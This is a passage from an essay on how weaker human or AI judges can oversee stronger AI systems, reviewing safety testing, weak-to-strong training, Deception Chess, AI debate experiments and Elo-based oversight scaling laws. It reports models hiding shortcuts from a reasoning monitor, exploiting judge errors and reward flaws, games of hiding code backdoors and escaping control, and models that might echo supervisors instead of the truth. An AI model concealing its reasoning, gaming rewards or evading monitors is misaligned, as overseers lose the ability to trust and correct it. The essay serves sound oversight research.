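2. A system that is better than the experts will sometimes disagree with them and be right.
3. The experts cannot distinguish these cases from the system's mistakes.
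4. They therefore reject the advice, and nobody learns that it would have worked.

People often judge a system by comparing its answers with experts' answers, but they don't always have to. A hospital can check a diagnostic system's answers against doctors' labels or against which patients turn out to be ill. The argument applies only where nobody records the outcome.

A better system will surely be right sometimes when experts are wrong, and the experts may reject its correct answer, much as Crafty rejected Kasparov's winning bishop move. But systems also disagree with experts because the systems are mistaken, and for a system near human level this may be the more common reason. If so, doctors who rejected all advice they disagreed with might be right most of the time.

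Whether experts can recognise good advice depends on how easily they can check it. A doctor who missed a faint shadow on a scan may see it once a model marks it, and a grandmaster may understand an engine's move after seeing the next few. But if the model relies on a slight pattern across a million patients, there may be nothing it can show the doctor. Even then, expert grades need not be meaningless, though Manheim suggests they would be. The chess engine Crafty was weaker than many of the champions it ranked, but it still put those who were far apart in strength in a sensible order.

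Doctors who reject a model's diagnosis can still find out later whether it was right. To put numbers on Manheim's example of the cancer scans, suppose doctors find 80 cancers, and a model finds the same 80 and 20 more. By the doctors' labels, a fifth of the model's detections are false alarms, while a second model that copies the doctors gets a perfect score. A year later, 15 of the 20 extra patients have cancer that doctors can see. Once the labels are corrected, the first model has found all 95 cancers with five false alarms, and the second has missed 15. Manheim accepts that such a check would work but thinks people are unlikely to bother. The obstacle is effort and cost, which a hospital could overcome by comparing old scans with later records.

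The argument is stronger for treatments, where a refusal leaves no outcome to check. Doctors disagree, so some patients may have received the treatment the model recommends, but comparing them with other patients is unreliable because they may have been healthier to begin with. A randomised trial solves that problem, provided that doctors consider the treatment promising enough to try. If nearly every doctor believes it would harm patients, no trial will take place, and Manheim's conclusion holds.

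### Safety

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena measures how helpful models are but not how safe they are. Votes would be a poor measure of safety anyway, because each voter sees only a few answers and a dangerous failure may be very rare.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. By the same reasoning as for chess engines, they need about 2.3 million conversations with each version to tell this model from one that fails half as often. At one minute per conversation, reading them would take one person about 20 years per version, and the reader would have to recognise every failure.

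These numbers would be manageable in chess, where a computer can play and score games at no risk to anyone. But nobody can let a model assist in thousands of real attacks to find out how often its safeguards fail. Developers instead ask it dangerous questions in a controlled setting, or have people try to provoke harmful behaviour (red teaming). Like the programs trained to beat KataGo, red teams can find weaknesses that random sampling would miss. Finding none, however, doesn't establish a failure rate, because a more skilful attacker might succeed.

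Other harms take too long to appear in a test. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on direct harm by malicious users. The company studied whether people were becoming emotionally reliant on the model, but did not yet use this research in its pre-release checks. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed this anyway, because emotional reliance can build up over months of conversations that the user enjoys.

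The most serious failures may also depend on conditions that testers can't safely create. For example, testers can't give a model control of thousands of real power grids to see how often it misuses them. They can give it a simulated grid, but if the model can tell the simulation from a real grid, good behaviour in a million simulations may not carry over. A chess engine can lose a test game without doing any harm, but a model's first failure on a real grid could be a disaster.

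### Where people can check

Approval is more trustworthy for tasks where people can recognise a good result. A joke is meant to amuse its listeners, so their votes measure its success directly. For many other tasks, checking the work takes less skill than doing it. Someone who can't write a program to sort holiday photos by date can still see whether the photos end up in the right order.

Voters also seem to notice bad citations in some settings. *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claims. These voters also favoured long answers less than Search Arena's voters did, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions marked them down when the citations in the text did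 not match the reference list. A reader can spot such a mismatch by scrolling down, without opening any sources. People who ask about scientific papers may also be more willing to check sources than people who want a restaurant recommendation.

More time makes people better judges as well. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the right answers to the questions. The evaluators who accepted most of the wrong answers failed at a task that other people had managed under better conditions.

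Training on approval can therefore improve a model, up to a point. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 answers, and users notice 90 of them. Training might remove all 90 and make the model far more reliable. But users would not notice the remaining ten, so their approval would be the same if the model made five hidden mistakes or fifty.

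## Helping weaker judges assess stronger systems

To remove mistakes that users don't notice, developers need better judges, or a way to train on poor judgements without copying their faults. Researchers call both approaches scalable oversight, because the aim is to keep supervising AI systems after they become stronger than their supervisors.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small language model stands in for people and a large one for a superhuman system. For each task, the researchers took three steps:

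1. They trained the small model on questions with correct answers. This model became the teacher.
2. They had the teacher answer new questions, and trained the large model, the student, on those answers, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This gave them a ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the distance between teacher and ceiling the student had covered:

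performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 85%, the student has recovered 10 of the 25 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 40% of the gap. A student that only copies its teacher would also be right 60% of the time and recover none of the gap.

A student can beat its teacher because it learned a great deal from text before this training began, so the teacher's answers may only need to show it which task to do. How well the student does also depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If the teacher gets a random fifth of chess positions wrong, the mistakes have no pattern to learn, and the rule that best fits its answers is still the correct one. But a student whose teacher always overrates captures can learn to overrate them too. Guid and Bratko's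 defence of Crafty as a judge of champions depended on a similar assumption, that the judge's errors are unrelated to the players'.

In the chess test, the models had to find the first move of the solution to puzzles from the website Lichess. Students recovered almost none of the gap when the teacher was among the smallest models, but could recover over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. With the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share than smaller ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise much stronger systems this way.

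Burns and colleagues got better results when the teacher trained a slightly larger model, which trained a larger one, which then trained the student. This helped the largest students most, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. But the method helped only slightly on language tasks, and not at all when the models had to predict which of several chatbot answers people would prefer.

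On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher, raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. On the preference task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is a particular problem because training on human approval relies on this kind of prediction.

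*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the weak teacher and its stronger student are close in size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures that differed from those the teacher had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its teacher.

### Advice from players who may be lying

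Another approach is to give the weaker judge some help. In October 2023 Zane, a member of the forum LessWrong, proposed testing this with chess. A weak player would get advice from several stronger ones, some of whom secretly wanted him to lose. The rules did not let the player find the best adviser by having them play one another, because the games were meant to model advice that nobody can test in advance.

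*Deception Chess*, which Zane posted that November, describes the first game. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the American scale, and the three advisers about 1500 to 1600. Zane advised honestly, while the other two lied. Alex's opponent was a Chess.com program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300.

Alex won. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score only about 9%, so the advice probably helped. But the program also gave away pawns for nothing. Alex had not worked out whom to trust, and at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser.

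The liars had their own difficulties. On move 21, Zane recommended an active queen move. aphyer privately agreed it was the best move but talked Alex out of it by inventing a danger that the queen would get trapped. Engine analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Later in the game, Zane suggested a sacrifice that led to a simple winning endgame, but it looked so suspicious that Alex refused. aphyer had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but the game ended before he could.

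Alex said he tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers. He found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one, and he avoided risky positions even when most of the advisers recommended them.

In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He was short of time and captured a rook on the advice of one of the liars, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. He lost, and said afterwards that he had been sure this liar was lying.

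Zane never organised a third game. The two results fit the idea that liars do better when the gap in skill is wider, but they also fit many other explanations. The second player was confused about chess notation, and nobody measured how either player would have done alone or with only honest advisers. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points in the player's score would take about 200 games with liars and 200 without, or about 1,000 hours of play at two and a half hours per game. One commenter suggested automating the experiment, with language models as the players and chess engines of different strengths informing the advisers.

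### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more formal version in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, a weaker judge decides which is right, and developers use the decisions to train the systems. The researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. If one system falsely claims a queen sacrifice wins, the other can name the reply that refutes it. A judge who would never have found that reply can still play it out on a board. This only works if the flaw can be shown in a form the judge can check, and if the judge does check it.

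Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise earlier experiments in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of that benefit may come simply from debaters quoting the relevant passage. In those experiments, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

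Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people, on scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well, such as mirror life. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words to defend its assigned statement, one true and the other false. The researchers recorded each person's opinion before and after the debate:

| Method | Right before | Right after |
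|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, arguing for either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and third rows are statistically significant. The percentages in the first row fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. With a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a group of that size, their accuracy after the debate was not clearly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Debate corrected some false beliefs but did not make these people reliable judges. On a related claim that the debaters had not discussed, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as the benefit carrying over, but by their own test the rise could easily be due to chance.

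AI judges gained less from debate than people did. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. These models started with far higher accuracy than the people, so they had less room to improve. Panels of AI judges did not help significantly. When the panel members were copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a judge who alone had the wrong answer was to correct it.

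*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. On programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

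For three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only the proposer's defence, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no clear difference for the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. This may explain the difference, but with only five pairs it remains a hypothesis. Nearly all the gain came from a single critique, such as an input on which the program fails, and further rounds of argument added nothing.

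Some judges may do better if the stronger models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. This may be because a strong judge can learn from two sides attacking each other, while a weak one gets confused.

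These experiments all concern judging, and debate has been tested less as a training method. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their reward less often than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI judge's ratings. They also mention an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's errors.

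### Ratings for overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the Elo formula to predict how well oversight will work as the gap in ability grows. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and the difference between the two players' ratings predicts how often the Guard succeeds.

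The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They assumed that a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to understand the game, then rises linearly with general ability, and stops rising once the model plays perfectly. They saw roughly this pattern in a simple game in which players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins.

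A weak Guard can also oversee a strong Houdini in stages. It first oversees a slightly stronger model, which then serves as the Guard for the next one. Smaller gaps make each stage safer, but every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final Houdini has 400 points more general ability than the first Guard, each point of general ability adds one point in the game, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability:

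| Stages | Guard's chance in each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Two stages are best here. Without the Guard's advantage, a single stage would succeed 9% of the time and two stages only 6%.

Engels and colleagues measured ratings in four games and calculated the chance of success for a 400-point gap, using the best number of stages:

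| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is far higher than the rest, but it is barely better than no oversight, because a judge who guesses succeeds half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap between judge and system grows, while in debate they approach 50%.

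The difficulties with chess ratings apply here too, and some are worse. The general ability scores come from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the answers they prefer. A 400-point lead means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model's answers about 91% of the time, and style may account for part of that preference. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and suspect that this explains some of the deviations they saw in the counting game.

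A rating in one of these games can also rise for reasons other than the skill the game is meant to test. Stronger models did better as Houdinis in Backdoor Code, but only because more of their altered programs worked. Among working programs, stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to hide the fault successfully. If future models learn to hide faults better, oversight success rates could fall faster than the fitted line predicts.

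The lines also have to extend beyond the models tested, as the Swedish chess association's list did when it kept rating new programs on a human scale without new games against humans. For their predictions, Engels and colleagues assumed that ability in the games never levels off. An Elo rating describes average results, so it would not reveal a Houdini with a single trick that always works, like the adversaries that beat KataGo. Multiplying the stages' success rates also assumes that the stages are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be in practice, which could make errors build up or shrink along the chain.

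In at least one of the games, Wargames, the outcome is less certain than a chess result because a third language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped. The researchers also assigned the models their roles, so the ratings measure how well the models act out an escape, which may differ from how well they could carry one out.

### Judging the steps

Someone who can't assess a whole answer may be able to assess its parts. Lean's kernel checks proofs this way, verifying that each step follows from earlier ones. Developers also learn more from feedback on steps than from a result alone. They can't tell from the result of a lost chess game which of sixty moves was the mistake. A judge who looks at the steps can also catch a model that gets the right result in the wrong way, for instance by deleting the test that its program was failing.

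The method assumes that the judge can recognise a good step. Tord Romstad observed that chess experts often approve of changes that make an engine's moves look purposeful but weaken its play. An engine that learned from experts' grades for single moves might well get worse. Small error rates also accumulate over many steps. A judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in 100 will reject about 18% of sound solutions with 20 steps.

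Developers also need the written steps to be the ones that produced the answer. Supervisors can read the reasoning that language models often write out before answering, but a model can leave out things that influence its answer. The training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for the shortcuts in its written reasoning shows what can go wrong.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning became far less common, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled, to 36.4%.

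If the number of shortcuts grew as fast as those features did, the model was taking 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it left unmentioned had risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

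This one small run doesn't count against checking steps in general. If a mathematician leaves out a step of a formal proof, the checker rejects the proof. In Google's run, the model could leave the shortcut out of its reasoning without losing anything, because the reasoning was not part of the solution. Judging steps is therefore safest where the steps are the product itself, and riskiest where they are the model's own account of how it reached its answer. Models differ in how well they control that account. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling it, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

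### Testing a method without an answer key

Researchers have tested all these methods on tasks where they could get the right answers. Burns and colleagues needed correct answers to calculate the ceiling, and Elasky and colleagues needed them to tell whether the critic was better than the judge. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because its researchers could detect shortcuts in the solutions. But people want scalable oversight for tasks where nobody has the correct answers.

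Burns and colleagues measured how much correct answers help in choosing when to stop training. Students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to learn their teacher's mistakes. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop training at the best point, students recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task and 15 points more on the language tasks. The researchers call this cheating, because nobody could do it on a task without known answers. They had also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development. To avoid choosing methods that had just been lucky, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end, much as Stockfish's developers measure progress in new games.

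There are good reasons to expect some of this success to carry over to problems that have no answer key. The judges in these experiments never saw the key, so their task would have been the same without one. The most useful critiques don't depend on a key either. If a critic names an input that crashes a program, the judge can run the program and confirm the crash, even if nobody knows how to write a correct version.

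However, questions with known answers may be easier to argue about than other questions, because somebody has already found a way to settle them. Elasky and colleagues say it is an open question whether their result extends to tasks that a program can't check. Burns and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. First, their models were trained on a great deal of human writing, so they had probably already learned from examples of people doing these tasks well, and the teacher only had to bring that knowledge out. No such examples exist for superhuman work. Second, future models may be better at predicting what a human supervisor would say, and could learn to give that answer instead of the true one. On a task with no answer key, such a model would look perfectly trained because it would always agree with its supervisor.

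How far the results carry over probably depends on whether the judge can check what would settle the dispute. The judge often can when the dispute is about a faulty program, but may not be able to when a model recommends a treatment because of a slight pattern in a million patients' records. If the judge can't check, a good record on programming problems is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

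Chess would allow a stricter test than any of these. Endgame tables give the true value of positions that even grandmasters misjudge unaided, so the judges' verdicts could be checked, and engines can argue both sides of a position better than any person. If club players judged these positions correctly after hearing engines debate them, debate would have worked beyond the limits of human expertise. But a chess argument usually ends in a line of moves that the judge can play through on a board, so even this success would be weak evidence that debate works when the judge has nothing to check.
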